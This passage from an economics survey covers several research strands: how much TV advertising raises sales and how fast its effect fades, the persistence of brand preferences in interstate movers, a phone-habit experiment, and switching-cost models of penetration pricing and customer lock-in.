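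Shapiro and colleagues isolated accidental variation in advertising by estimating a separate equation for each brand, adjusting for each store's normal sales, the week of the year and national changes from month to month. They had to assume that advertisers do not respond to short-lived changes in demand in particular cities. As a check, they compared counties on either side of borders between television markets, where similar shoppers see different amounts of advertising.

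The main measure is the long-run elasticity, the percentage increase in current and future sales from 1 percent more advertising now. With no adjustments, the median brand had an elasticity of 0.030. Adjusting for differences between stores reduced it to 0.022, and adjusting for the season reduced it to 0.015. With all the adjustments it was 0.014, so more than half of the original association reflected where and when firms chose to advertise. The border comparison gave almost the same median.

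An elasticity of 0.014 means that a brand that advertises 10 percent more sells 0.14 percent more. For two thirds of the brands, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. Lack of data does not explain this, because the median elasticity was even lower, at 0.0085, among the 157 brands with the more precise estimates.

However, advertising had a statistically significant negative effect for about 7 percent of brands. If advertising did nothing, chance alone should produce this result for about 2.5 percent. Either some confounding remains, which Shapiro and colleagues consider implausible, or the standard errors are somewhat too small.

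Earlier surveys of published estimates, by Gert Assmus and colleagues in 1984 and by two other teams in 2011, reported average long-run elasticities above 0.15. Those averages may be too high, because researchers may have been more likely to publish large effects and many of the underlying studies may have controlled poorly for the timing of campaigns. Experiments run between 1982 and 1988, which Leonard Lodish and colleagues summarised in 1995, are a better comparison. Researchers used cable television to show randomly chosen households different amounts of advertising, and the average elasticity for established products was 0.05. Shapiro and colleagues get an average of 0.023, about half as much, and suggest that television advertising may have become less effective since then. But each of the older experiments had at most about 3,000 households, so it could easily have missed an effect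 of this size.

The 288 brands provide much less information about how long the effects last. For their main results, Shapiro and colleagues assumed a weekly retention rate of 0.9 because other researchers had used similar values. The *Supplement to “TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability”* (2021) reports estimates with other rates.

| Weekly retention rate ρ | Half-life in weeks | Median long-run elasticity |
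|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.0023 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0050 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.0064 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.0140 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.0145 |
| 1 (equal weight for a year) | none | 0.0067 |
| Estimated for each brand | varies | 0.0090 |

The median effect is small in every row, but it is six times as large at a retention rate of 0.9 as at zero. The share of brands with a significantly positive effect changes less, from 18 to 29 percent across the fixed rates.

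Estimating the retention rate for each brand, as in the last row, works badly when the effect of advertising is close to zero. If commercials don't affect sales, it doesn't matter how fast their effect fades, so every retention rate fits equally well. Shapiro and colleagues note that the estimate then tends to end up at one of the limits they set, 0 or 1.

Slow fading is also hard to detect because the advertising stock changes so little. For the median brand, after all the adjustments, weekly advertising varied by 41 percent of its average, but the stock built from it, at a retention rate of 0.9, varied by only 3 percent.

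### Whether the advertising pays

With a half-life of 6.6 weeks, advertising effects fade fast enough that the static rule of Dorfman and Steiner is a good approximation. The median brand in the sample spent 2.8 percent of its sales on television advertising. If it kept 30 percent of each extra dollar of sales before advertising costs, then at an advertising elasticity of 0.014 its last dollar of advertising brought in 0.014 × 0.3/0.028, or 15 cents. The elasticity would have had to be 0.093 for that dollar to break even.

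This threshold lies between the earlier estimates. At an elasticity of 0.15, the figure from the surveys of published estimates, the last dollar of advertising would have brought in $1.61, and the firm should have advertised more, but at the 0.05 found in the cable experiments, it would have brought in 54 cents, and the firm should have advertised less.

Shapiro and colleagues estimated whether advertising paid for each brand, using its own sales and advertising costs. They did not know the manufacturers' profit margins, so they tried 20, 30 and 40 percent. They compared a normal week's advertising with none in that week, leaving all other weeks unchanged. At a margin of 30 percent, the median brand lost 88 cents of each dollar it spent. Only 12 percent of brands made a profit on a week's advertising, and 68 percent made a statistically significant loss. Even at a margin of 40 percent, only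 17 percent of brands made a profit. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that most firms advertise too much.

These results do not show that the firms should stop advertising. Compared with no advertising at all, the existing schedule was profitable for 34 percent of brands at a margin of 30 percent, and the median loss was 57 cents per dollar spent. The return on the whole schedule is better than the marginal return because the equation has diminishing returns, so the first few commercials raise sales more than the last. It is also less certain, because it is unclear for 58 percent of brands whether the schedule made or lost money, and the calculation relies on the assumed shape of the sales curve at very low levels of advertising. A more flexible curve gave similar elasticities overall, but this only partly supports the estimate of what would happen if a large brand stopped advertising.

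Shapiro and colleagues suggest why firms might overspend on advertising. Managers may fear for their jobs if someone shows that their campaigns lose money. They may start from the common belief that advertising works and give too little weight to weak results. Or their analysts may mistake seasonal demand for the effect of commercials. The losses are also small enough to overlook, since the median brand would save at most 2.8 percent of its sales by cancelling all its television advertising.

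The estimates cover established products, and a new brand that few people have heard of may gain more from each commercial. The estimates would also miss very long-lasting effects. If decades of commercials had given people in Chicago a constant liking for one brand of soup, the equations would treat the resulting sales as part of the normal sales of Chicago stores. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against buying another week of advertising than against the value of all the advertising a brand has bought since its launch.

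### Depreciation rates in economic accounts

Economists who measure the capital of whole countries also have to estimate δ, usually without brand-level sales data. Official national accounts largely avoid this by treating advertising as a current expense. Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel, who added intangible capital to the American growth accounts in the 2000s, assumed that brand capital loses 60 percent of its value a year. The table compares their rate with the others.

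| Source of the rate | Loss per year | Half-life | Estimated or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palda, Lydia Pinkham, yearly data | 37% | 1.5 years | Estimated |
| Lambin, European brands | about 50% | 1 year | Estimated |
| Corrado, Hulten and Sichel | 60% | 9 months | Assumed |
| Thomas, soft drinks and cigarettes | 80% or more | 5 months or less | Estimated |
| Leone's survey, corrected for the data interval | 95–99% | 7–12 weeks | Estimated |
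| Shapiro and colleagues, main results | 99.6% | 6.6 weeks | Assumed |

The two assumed rates imply very different amounts of capital. If a brand spends the same sum every week, its stock levels off at ten weeks' worth of advertising when the weekly retention rate is 0.9, and at 57 weeks' worth when the loss is 60 percent a year. An economist who switched from the slower rate to the faster one would cut the brand capital in the accounts by more than four fifths without any new evidence about consumers.

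## Preferences built by use: interstate movers and smartphone users

Weekly sales records miss a shopper's lifelong liking for a brand, but it becomes visible when she moves. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) compared Americans who had moved between states with people who had stayed, and found that brand preferences take decades to fade. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) paid smartphone users to cut back for three weeks and found a habit that fades in weeks. Both studies model the preference stock as the result of past use and leave out advertising.

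### What people buy after they move

The purchase data came from 38,098 households that scanned their groceries at home between October 2006 and October 2008. The households also reported in a survey where their main shopper was born and how long he or she had lived in the current state. In each of 238 product categories, Bronnenberg and colleagues looked only at the two best-selling brands. The top brand averaged 63 percent of the two brands' combined purchases, but its share varied across states, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

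Suppose lifelong residents of one state choose the top brand of coffee 50 percent of the time, and lifelong residents of another choose it 70 percent of the time. Someone who moves from the first state to the second will soon choose it about 62 percent of the time, which closes 60 percent of the gap. Moving changed the prices, shops and local advertisements she encounters but not her past, so Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining 40 percent of the gap to preferences she brought with her. After 25 years, half of that remainder has closed, and she chooses the brand 66 percent of the time. Even 50 years after a move, the difference between movers and lifelong residents is statistically detectable.

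People who moved after the age of 25 also converged on the habits of their new state, so these preferences are not fixed in childhood. The older people were when they moved, the more slowly they changed.

The slow part of the pattern comes from comparing people who moved recently with people who moved long ago, not from following individual movers for 50 years. Bronnenberg and colleagues could observe the initial jump directly because 226 people in the sample had moved during the previous two years. Before moving, those who moved in the second of those years bought much the same brands as people who had stayed in their birth state.

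### Brand capital

To turn this pattern into a rate of fading, Bronnenberg and colleagues wrote the probability y that a person chooses the top brand as

y = αμ + (1 − α)k.

Here μ is the probability that a consumer who had never bought either brand would choose the top one, given local prices, shelf space and advertising. The brand capital k is a weighted average of the top brand's share of the consumer's purchases in each earlier year, and each year's weight is multiplied by ρ with every year that passes. The estimates are 0.623 for α and 0.974 a year for the retention rate ρ, so a year's purchases take 26.5 years to lose half their weight.

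Brand capital differs from goodwill in the Nerlove–Arrow model, which disappears if the firm stops advertising. If our mover gave up coffee for ten years, the weights on her past purchases would all shrink by the same proportion, so her preference would not change. Only new purchases can change it, and some of those are of her old favourite. The more years of purchases she made before moving, the longer her preference takes to change. At the estimated values, someone who moves at 10 closes half of the remaining gap in about 15 years, and someone who moves at 30 needs about 29.

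The same estimates imply that a temporary discount does little to build this durable preference. Bronnenberg and colleagues imagine two brands with half the market each and have one cut its price by about 15 percent. That brand's share rises immediately to 56.2 percent. If the cut is permanent, the share climbs toward 60 percent over several decades. If the old price returns after a year, the share drops back to 50.1 percent, because one year is a small part of a lifetime of purchases.

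That last 0.1 point fades very slowly, but it is small. If the interest rate is 5 percent and the 0.1 point fades by about 2 percent a year, the investment rule m/(r + δ) values it at roughly 1.4 points of market share for a single year. The discount itself brought in 6.2 points, so the firm should offer the discount only if it nearly pays for itself in the first year.

### The advantage of being first

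In a simulation by Bronnenberg and colleagues, one brand sold alone for five years before an otherwise identical rival entered the market. The rival needed 60 percent of the shelf space, or a price 15 percent below the first brand's, to catch up in a little over a decade. To catch up in two years, it needed three quarters of the shelf space or a discount of more than 30 percent. When the first brand had a 15-year head start, the rival had to hold 60 percent of the shelf space for 23 years to catch up.

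Whether a rival would pay for all this depends on its costs and on how the first brand responds, which the simulation leaves out. A second simulation assumed that shops give each brand shelf space in proportion to its sales. The leading brand began with 75 percent of the market, and random shocks moved the shares every year for a century. At the estimated retention rate, the leader finished within 10 percentage points of its original share in 72 percent of the runs. When Bronnenberg and colleagues reduced retention to 0.224 a year, it did so in only 22 percent, about as often as expected if the starting point no longer mattered.

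This fits an earlier finding by Bronnenberg, Sanjay Dhar and Dubé that the first brand to enter a local market often still leads there, even when it arrived a century ago. Habit alone could hardly sustain a lead that long, because few living customers can remember a time before the brand's rival was available. But shops also give the leader extra space, which attracts people who have no preference yet, and the two effects together could sustain it.

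### Other reasons why movers might differ

People who leave Ohio for Texas may already have somewhat Texan tastes. If so, their purchases after moving would fall between the two states' patterns even if experience had no effect. Recent movers' purchases before they left are evidence against this, though not conclusive. On average, those purchases were 9 percent of the way from the origin state's pattern to the destination's, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 21 percent.

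A stronger test uses brands introduced after the move. Someone who left Ohio in 1970 cannot have built up a preference there between two brands that both first appeared in 1980. If movers simply had different tastes, her birth state should still help predict which of the two she buys. Bronnenberg and colleagues found no sign that it did among 52 pairs of brands introduced in 1955 or later. People who moved after a pair was introduced did show the usual slow convergence.

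The method also uses current market shares as a guide to past ones, because nobody recorded what movers saw in shops when they were young. It requires only that shares have not drifted in a consistent direction. Newspaper surveys from 1948 to 1968 covered 27 of the categories. Individual market shares had changed a lot since then, but with no consistent drift.

It is harder to say what brand capital consists of. Bronnenberg and colleagues use "brand preference" to mean willingness to pay, whatever the reason for it, and acknowledge that their data cannot fully separate habit from learning about quality, old advertising or the influence of other people. Learning alone seems unlikely to explain the slowest part of the adjustment. The typical household bought one of the two brands about five times in two years, so closing half of the remaining gap took about 60 purchases. A shopper needs fewer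 purchases than that to learn what a coffee tastes like, although someone who never tries the other brand may not learn how it tastes.

Past experience had more weight in heavily advertised categories and in those, such as beer and soft drinks, where other people can see the brand. This suggests that advertising and visibility to others matter. But preferences also persisted considerably in the other categories, and the rate of fading did not differ significantly. These comparisons cannot establish causes, since firms may advertise most where loyalty is already strong.

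A difference in experience can also look like a generational difference in taste. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Joo report in *Millennials and the Takeoff of Craft Brands* that Millennials buy more craft beer than older Americans. Millennials may have different tastes, or they may have spent less of their drinking lives in a market where a few large breweries made nearly all the beer.

### Customers who see the habit coming

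The customers in the brand capital model are myopic: they buy what they like best today without considering how it will affect what they want later. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, worked out what changes when people do consider this. A person's well-being in their model depends on current consumption c and on a stock H of past consumption, which follows the same kind of equation as goodwill:

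dH/dt = c − δH.

If the good is harmful, a larger stock makes the person worse off later, perhaps through bad health or lower earnings. Someone with foresight therefore adds the expected future cost to the price in the shop, and Becker and Murphy call the total the full price. Suppose each unit of stock does harm worth h per year. The same sum that gives the value of goodwill to a seller gives the cost of the habit to the buyer:

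full price = market price + h/(r + δ).

If a product costs 1 and h is 0.15, a buyer with an interest rate of 5 percent and a stock that fades by 25 percent a year should act as if the price were 1.50. If the habit is beneficial, h is negative, so she should act as if the price were below 1 and buy more than her immediate enjoyment would justify. A myopic buyer considers only the 1 she pays now.

Foresight does not rule out addiction. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted when consuming more now leads him to consume more later. Past consumption can make the next unit more attractive, but it can also make the next unit do more damage, which raises the full price. Let u be his payoff at each moment, including any effect on earnings, and let subscripts stand for second derivatives. He is potentially addicted if

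(r + 2δ)u_cH > −u_HH.

The left side is larger for people who discount the future heavily and for habits that fade quickly, because the later damage counts for less. For a completely myopic person, it is enough that past consumption makes present consumption more attractive.

When this feedback is very strong, moderate consumption is unstable. A person slightly above the balancing point consumes more and more, and a person slightly below it eventually stops. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why many people smoke heavily or not at all while relatively few smoke a little, and why people tend to quit strong addictions abruptly.

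Smokers who know that cigarettes will cost more next year have a reason to smoke less this year, so that they will want fewer when the price goes up. Researchers can therefore use future price rises to test whether smokers look ahead. *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1990) estimated that a 10 percent price rise lasting one period reduced smoking by 3 percent in that period, 1.5 percent in the next and about 0.7 percent in the one before. The paper interpreted the reduction before the price rise as evidence of foresight. But governments and tobacco companies do not raise prices at random, and something else may have reduced smoking at the same time.

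### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott and colleagues could assign the price at random. Between March and July 2020 they studied 1,933 American adults with Android phones, recruited through online advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. An app recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

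A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They learned about the offer three weeks before it began. During those three weeks, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the other participants, a reduction of 39 percent. After the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that.

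In the model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to these results, a share ρ of the habit stock survives each three-week period, and each unit of stock adds λ to use:

Hₜ₊₁ = ρ(Hₜ + xₜ),

where x is use. The estimates are ρ = 0.30 and λ = 1.15. Of the 56 minutes, the fraction λρ, or about a third, persists into the first unpaid period. If the habit then merely faded, about 6 minutes would be left in the second. The actual figure was 12, because people had also used their phones less during the first unpaid period, which kept their habit stock low.

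Without renewal by use, the stock has a half-life of only 12 days. Because use renews the stock, the effect on use is multiplied by ρ(1 + λ), or 0.64, every three weeks, which gives a half-life of about 33 days. If λ were above 2.3, twice its estimated value, this factor would exceed 1 and the effect would grow after the payments stopped, as in Becker and Murphy's unstable case.

The two parameters come from only three treatment effects and fit them exactly, so the experiment cannot test the assumption that the habit fades by the same percentage in every period.

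If habits respond in the same way to an increase in use, an app's owner has a reason to invest in them. Adding up the effects in later periods gives 0.34/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.95. An app that gets someone to use it for an extra hour a day for three weeks would therefore gain nearly the same amount of extra use afterwards. Its owner could spend up to the revenue from almost two hours of use to obtain one extra hour at the start. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief that follows up the experiment, that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

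### Knowing about a habit without acting on it

The participants understood the habit well. Before they knew who would receive the offer, they predicted that the payments would reduce their use by an average of 52 minutes a day, close to the actual reduction of 56. Those who received the offer also predicted that part of the reduction would last after the payments ended, and if anything they overestimated how much.

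They had three weeks to act on this knowledge, and text messages reminded them of the dates. Cutting back early would have weakened the habit and made the paid reduction easier. According to the model, people with full foresight would have used the apps for 16 minutes less a day during the wait. The actual reduction was 5 minutes a day over the whole wait and 2 minutes in its second half, when foresight should have had the greater effect. Using the second half, Allcott and colleagues estimated that the response was 12 percent of what full foresight would produce.

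They describe this as projection bias, meaning that people choose as if their future wants will be the same as their present ones. The result need not conflict with the cigarette study. A test that rejects complete myopia shows only that people give the future some weight, which is consistent with a weight of 10 percent. If the buyer in the earlier example counted only 10 percent of the future cost of her habit, she would act as if the price were 1.05 instead of 1.50. A firm that wanted to build her habit would have to compensate her very little.

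### How much use comes from poor self-control

A person can also foresee a habit, want to avoid it and still give in. To measure this, Allcott and colleagues gave 60 percent of the participants, chosen independently of the payments, a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. New limits took effect the next day, so people could restrict their future use but not quickly change their minds.

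The tool was optional, but 89 percent of participants set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Participants asked Allcott and colleagues for an average of $4.20 to give up the tool for three weeks, whereas people with no wish to restrain themselves would have accepted any payment.

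The study's better-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use (48 minutes a day), comes from the model. The tool reduced use by 24 minutes a day in its first three weeks, and Allcott and colleagues assumed that it removed all temptation. Over time, lower use should also weaken the habit, which doubles the reduction at the estimated values of ρ and λ.

The experiment did not show this doubling. If a weaker habit had reinforced the limits, their effect should have grown from one period to the next, but it shrank slightly. To explain this, Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the tool, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. On the other hand, the tool probably did not remove all temptation, since many people could override their limits after a delay, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers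 tried gave a figure above 31 percent. The 31 percent depends on how habits build up over a period longer than the experiment, which measured only the 16 percent effect of one tool.

Participants also differed widely from the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The brief adds that the participants were not representative of American adults, that none were under 18, and that short video feeds have become much more popular since 2020. It also cites two other experiments, published in 2020 and 2025, in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram for several weeks, but it cites them for their effects on well-being, not for how long the change in use lasted.

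### Why the rates are so far apart

| What fades | Retention rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a television commercial on sales (assumed rate) | 0.9 per week | 6.6 weeks |
| Phone habit stock | 0.30 per three weeks | 12 days |
| Effect of a three-week cut on phone use | 0.64 per three weeks | 33 days |
| Weight of one year's purchases in brand capital | 0.974 per year | 26.5 years |

Repeat purchases explain part of the difference. A commercial stops adding to goodwill when it goes off the air, but a customer who likes a brand keeps buying it, and each purchase adds to the stock. In the phone experiment, this renewal nearly tripled the half-life. It cannot explain a difference between weeks and decades, however, and the 26.5-year half-life already excludes it, since that figure measures only how slowly the weight of past purchases decays.

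Most of the difference comes from how long a period each study could observe. Advertising researchers compare a few weeks of heavier and lighter advertising, whereas someone who moves at 40 has decades of purchases behind her. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that this is why studies of temporary advertising have found no long-run effects. Even a year-long price cut leaves behind only 1.6 percent of its initial effect, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales.

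The phone experiment could have missed a slow component in the same way. Allcott and colleagues modeled each person as having a constant underlying demand for the apps. If ten years of Facebook use had created part of that demand, three weeks of lower use would hardly have changed it, and they would have counted it as taste. The study of movers could have missed a fast component. A grocery habit that disappeared within two months of a move would appear as part of the immediate 60 percent jump, together with the effects of new prices and new shops.

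People may well have both kinds of preference, a habit that responds within days and a slower liking that reflects years of experience. Bronnenberg and colleagues say this about groceries, where other research has found that price cuts lasting days or weeks have large effects on what people buy next. Using the wrong half-life could lead a firm to pay far too much for a month of free samples, if it used 26.5 years, or to sell the position it built over ten years as the only brand in town for far too little, if it used 33 days.

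## Penetration pricing and customer lock-in

Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that a year-long discount creates almost no lasting preference for a grocery brand. Yet banks give gifts to new customers, and a manufacturer may sell a printer for less than it costs to make. These offers can be profitable because customers would lose something by leaving, whether or not they have come to like the product. Economists use the term penetration pricing for charging less than the price that would maximise current profit in order to win customers who will pay more later.

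### What ties a customer to a seller

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) lists other investments, besides bank accounts and familiar software, that a customer would have to repeat with a new seller. She may have bought equipment that fits only one supplier's products, or paid a high price for a first unit that lets her buy later ones cheaply. An AI assistant's memory of its user may be a newer example.

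Some switching costs, such as the cost of learning to use a new program, arise only once. A customer who has learned two programs can move between them freely, so if she leaves a firm and later returns, the learning cost no longer deters her from going back to its rival. A transaction cost, such as returning rented equipment and renting from someone else, arises every time she switches. She therefore gains less by switching, and Nilssen showed in 1992 that transaction costs lead to lower prices for new customers and higher prices for loyal ones than learning costs do.

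Firms can also create switching costs by contract, as airlines do with frequent-flyer programmes. A passenger who changes airlines loses her free flight, but the airline saves the cost of providing it, so society as a whole need not lose anything.

Finally, switching costs can be psychological. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1956 study by Jack Brehm as evidence that people come to prefer products they have already chosen or received. Psychologists explain this as a way to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, such as "I chose this one" and "the other one was better". Here the switching cost is a change of taste, because the customer ranks the same options differently after choosing. If this happens often, a firm that wins a customer on price alone may also be investing in her preferences.

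The models below combine all these costs in s and assume that customers know every firm's product and its quality from the start.

### A bargain followed by a high price

In the simplest model, two identical firms compete for one customer, who buys one unit in each of two periods. A unit costs c₁ to supply in the first period and c₂ in the second. The firms cannot commit to future prices, and nobody discounts the future.

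In the second period, the customer already has a supplier, and switching to the other firm would cost her s. The other firm will not charge less than c₂, so her supplier can charge just under c₂ + s and keep her, earning a profit of s. Both firms know this in the first period, so they undercut each other until the first-period price is c₁ − s.

If each unit costs 20 to produce and the switching cost s is 10, a customer pays 10 for the first unit and 30 for the second. The total is 40, the same as without switching costs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later profit of 10 is worth 9 to the firms at the start, so the first price is 11.

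Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs". They point out that the first price, though below cost, is not predatory. It also makes no difference whether the customer looks ahead, since either firm would charge her 30 later.

A customer's foresight does matter if the firms have different costs. Suppose that the first unit costs both firms 20 to supply, the second unit costs firm A 15 and firm B 20, and a customer's switching cost is 10. A's customer would later pay 30, which is B's cost plus the switching cost, and B's customer would pay 25. B would earn 5 from its customer in the second period, so it can lower its first price to 15. A then has to charge just under 15 to win a short-sighted customer. A customer who looks ahead saves about 5 on the first unit, because she knows A's second price will be 5 higher than B's and will only choose A if it charges just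 under 10.

### A market with new customers in every period

Now suppose the market never ends. New customers arrive in every period, each customer stays in the market for another period with probability φ, and any number of identical firms can enter. In this version, which Klemperer developed in 1983, some firms specialise in selling to new customers, and firms that already have customers sell only to their existing customers.

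An old customer can always leave for a firm that is courting new ones, so her supplier can charge at most s more than the price for new customers. Call that price c − x, where x is the firm's loss on a customer's first purchase. Old customers then pay c − x + s, and the firm earns s − x from each of them per period. Since each further period of profit arrives later and only if the customer is still in the market, the whole stream is worth

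φγ(s − x) / (1 − φγ)

at the time of her first purchase. This is the value of a fading preference from the basic calculation, with φ in place of the retention rate ρ. The extra φ in the numerator allows for the chance that she leaves before the firm has earned anything.

Entrants compete until the loss x equals the value of this stream, and solving for x gives φγs. Hence

new customers pay c − φγs,

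old customers pay c + (1 − φγ)s.

With c = 20, s = 10, φ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, these prices are 12.8 and 22.8. The firm invests φγs, or 7.2, in each new customer. It then earns 2.8 in each later period she remains in the market, and the present value of those profits is 7.2.

The table gives the prices for other values of φ and γ.

| Chance of staying φ | Discount factor γ | Invested in each customer | New customers pay | Old customers pay |
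|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 22.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 20.6 |

An old customer would lose 10 by leaving, but she pays only 2.8 above cost because other firms would sell to her below cost. The more these firms invest in new customers this way, the less her own supplier can charge. If firms count only current profit, as in the first row, nobody offers a discount and old customers pay the full 30.

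No customer switches in this model, so none incurs the switching cost, and Farrell and Klemperer describe the outcome as socially efficient. This requires every customer to have the same switching cost and the same chance of staying, and to value the product at more than the price that old customers pay.

At the start of a period, an old customer is worth 2.8/(1 − 0.72) = 10 to her supplier, which equals s. In the *Journal of Economic Theory*, Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos prove a related result for a single incumbent that faces new entrants in every period. If all customers have the same switching cost, the incumbent earns no more over an unlimited future than it would if there were only one period, because entrants are willing to pay more to win customers who will stay longer.

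If switching costs differ among customers, the incumbent gains from having more customers with low switching costs, even though they are the easiest to lose. An entrant that wants the customers with high switching costs has to offer a very low price, which presumably also attracts many customers with low switching costs, from whom it can earn little later.

### Investing and harvesting

The firm's general problem is to choose a price today when its current customers affect its future profits. Let σ be the size of the firm's customer base, π its current profit and V the present value of all its profits from now on. Farrell and Klemperer write

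Vₜ = πₜ + γVₜ₊₁(σₜ).

At the best price p, a small increase would change current profit and discounted future profit by equal and opposite amounts:

∂πₜ/∂pₜ = −γ × (∂Vₜ₊₁/∂σₜ) × (∂σₜ/∂pₜ).

The firm loses customers when it raises its price, so the last factor is negative. If a larger customer base raises future profits, the right side is positive, and the firm could increase its current profit by charging more. Its price is therefore below the one that maximises current profit.

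Suppose a firm has a unit cost of 20 and sells to 100 − 2p customers at a price of p. Its current profit is highest at a price of 35, where it has 30 customers and earns 450. If each customer also adds 7.2 to the present value of later profits, the firm should act as if its unit cost were 12.8. It should then charge 31.4, which brings in 37.2 customers on average and a current profit of 424. Compared with charging 35, this lowers current profit by 26 but raises the present value of later profits by 52. The price stays well above the unit cost, so penetration pricing does not have to involve a loss.

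In *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1995), a firm chooses between a low price to capture market share and a high price to harvest profits from locked-in customers. It invests more in market share when its market is growing, and harvests more when interest rates rise or it is short of cash, an effect economists have looked for in supermarket prices. However, taking a rival's customers can provoke the rival to price so aggressively that the firm would have done better not to take them. A monopolist may also have less reason to invest, since its customers have no other seller to buy from.

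In the example, the 37.2 customers bring in 268 in later profits, yet the firm gives up only 26 to attract them, because most would have bought at a price of 35 anyway. The rule sets the cost of the last customer equal to her later value, but it does not equate the total discount with the total later profit. In Klemperer's 1987 models, switching costs can therefore raise or lower the profits of competing firms, even though each firm cuts its price to win customers.

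### One price for old and new customers

Many firms cannot tell old and new customers apart, so they have to choose one price for both. Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-period Competition with Switching Costs*, analyse two such firms in a market with no final period, where some customers leave and others arrive in every period. Firm i charges

pᵢ = cᵢ + A + Bσᵢ + D(cⱼ − cᵢ),

where cᵢ is its own unit cost, cⱼ is its rival's, σᵢ is its market share in the previous period, and A, B and D are positive constants.

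Because B is positive, the firm with more locked-in customers charges more. Raising the price by 1 earns an extra 80 from 80 locked-in customers but only 20 from 20, while both firms risk losing the same new customers. The larger firm therefore harvests its existing customers with a higher price, and its rival wins most of the new ones.

As a result, large market shares shrink. Each period, the gap between a firm's share and its long-run share falls to a fraction μ of its previous size, where μ is less than one half. If μ is 0.3, a firm that starts with 80 percent of the market and has a long-run share of 50 percent will have 59 percent after one period and about 53 percent after two.

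In Bronnenberg and colleagues' simulations of grocery brands, by contrast, the leader usually kept most of its lead for a century. Shops gave the leader extra shelf space, which Beggs and Klemperer's model does not include. Farrell and Klemperer add that a large firm may charge less than its rival and keep growing if its size lowers its costs.

Beggs and Klemperer find that switching costs raise prices and profits, and that this result does not depend much on their specific assumptions. Farrell and Klemperer give two reasons. A firm competes less hard for new customers because a rival that wins them will have more locked-in customers and so will charge more in the next period. Customers who look ahead also expect a firm with a low price today to raise it after winning more customers, so a price cut attracts fewer of them.

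The second reason depends on what customers expect. In a 1984 model by von Weizsäcker, firms commit to one price forever, while customers are unsure of their future tastes. A customer who will be tied to her choice for years then gives more weight to the lasting price difference than to her current tastes, so switching costs lower prices. Farrell and Klemperer consider higher prices more likely overall, but they cite work by Doganoglu in which small switching costs can reduce prices when buyers have to try a product to learn its quality.

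Market shares may not adjust steadily either. To (1996) modeled two firms whose customers stay in the market for a limited time. One firm charges a high price to its many old customers while the other charges a low price and wins the newcomers, and the firms may then switch roles.

A new firm can benefit from established firms' high prices because it has no existing customers to exploit and can charge less to attract people new to the market. Beggs and Klemperer find that switching costs therefore make entry more attractive, even though many customers are already locked in to other firms. Winning those customers is much harder than attracting new ones. If the incumbent charges 25 and everyone has a switching cost of 10, the entrant has to charge less than 15 to win the incumbent's customers, and it must offer the same price to new customers who would have bought at 24. Klemperer showed in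 1987 that an incumbent can also cut its price before a rival enters, to lock in the customers the rival would need.

### Why later gains may not reach customers

In the free-entry model, firms set a low first price that gives customers the full value of what the firms will later earn from them. This is not possible if the first price cannot fall far enough. With a switching cost of 30 instead of 10, the price for new customers would be −1.6, so firms would have to pay people to take the product. Such offers attract people who take the money and never buy again. Firms may also worry that regular customers will resent a large discount for new ones.

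If firms in the original example cannot sell below cost, new customers pay 20, and old customers pay 30 because their best alternative is now 20. Each new customer is worth 25.7 in later profits, and firms can still compete for her by spending up to that amount on marketing. They end up with no profit, while customers pay 7.2 more in every period than they would if firms competed on price. Farrell and Klemperer warn that customers can lose this way even when firms are no better off.

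Customers may also buy the wrong amounts. Klemperer showed in 1987 that when people buy more at lower prices, firms sell too much in the first period and too little in the second. His later example is an underpriced printer that takes expensive ink. People may buy a better printer than they need and then use it too little. If the ink for a photograph costs 1 to make but sells for 3, someone who values the print at 2 will not make it, and neither she nor the firm benefits.

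A supplier can also exploit locked-in customers by letting quality decline, so a contract that fixes only the price does not fully protect them.

Competition also works poorly when a dissatisfied customer has only one other firm to go to. In Chen's 1997 model, two firms offer lower prices to each other's customers, and some customers with low switching costs accept. The firm they join does not have to bid against anyone else for them, so it can keep part of what it will earn. Taylor later found that with three or more firms selling the same product, at least two bid for every customer who is willing to leave, and they compete away their expected profits from her. In Chen's model, firms would earn more if they could not make these offers, but customers may not benefit from them either, because those who move bear the cost of switching.

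### Customers who expect to switch later

Competition for new customers works only if they care which firm they start with. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2021), in *Procrastination Markets*, study customers who care too little because they wrongly expect to switch soon. Such a customer gives all future costs only a fraction β of the weight she gives to costs today, and she mistakenly believes that this impatience will pass.

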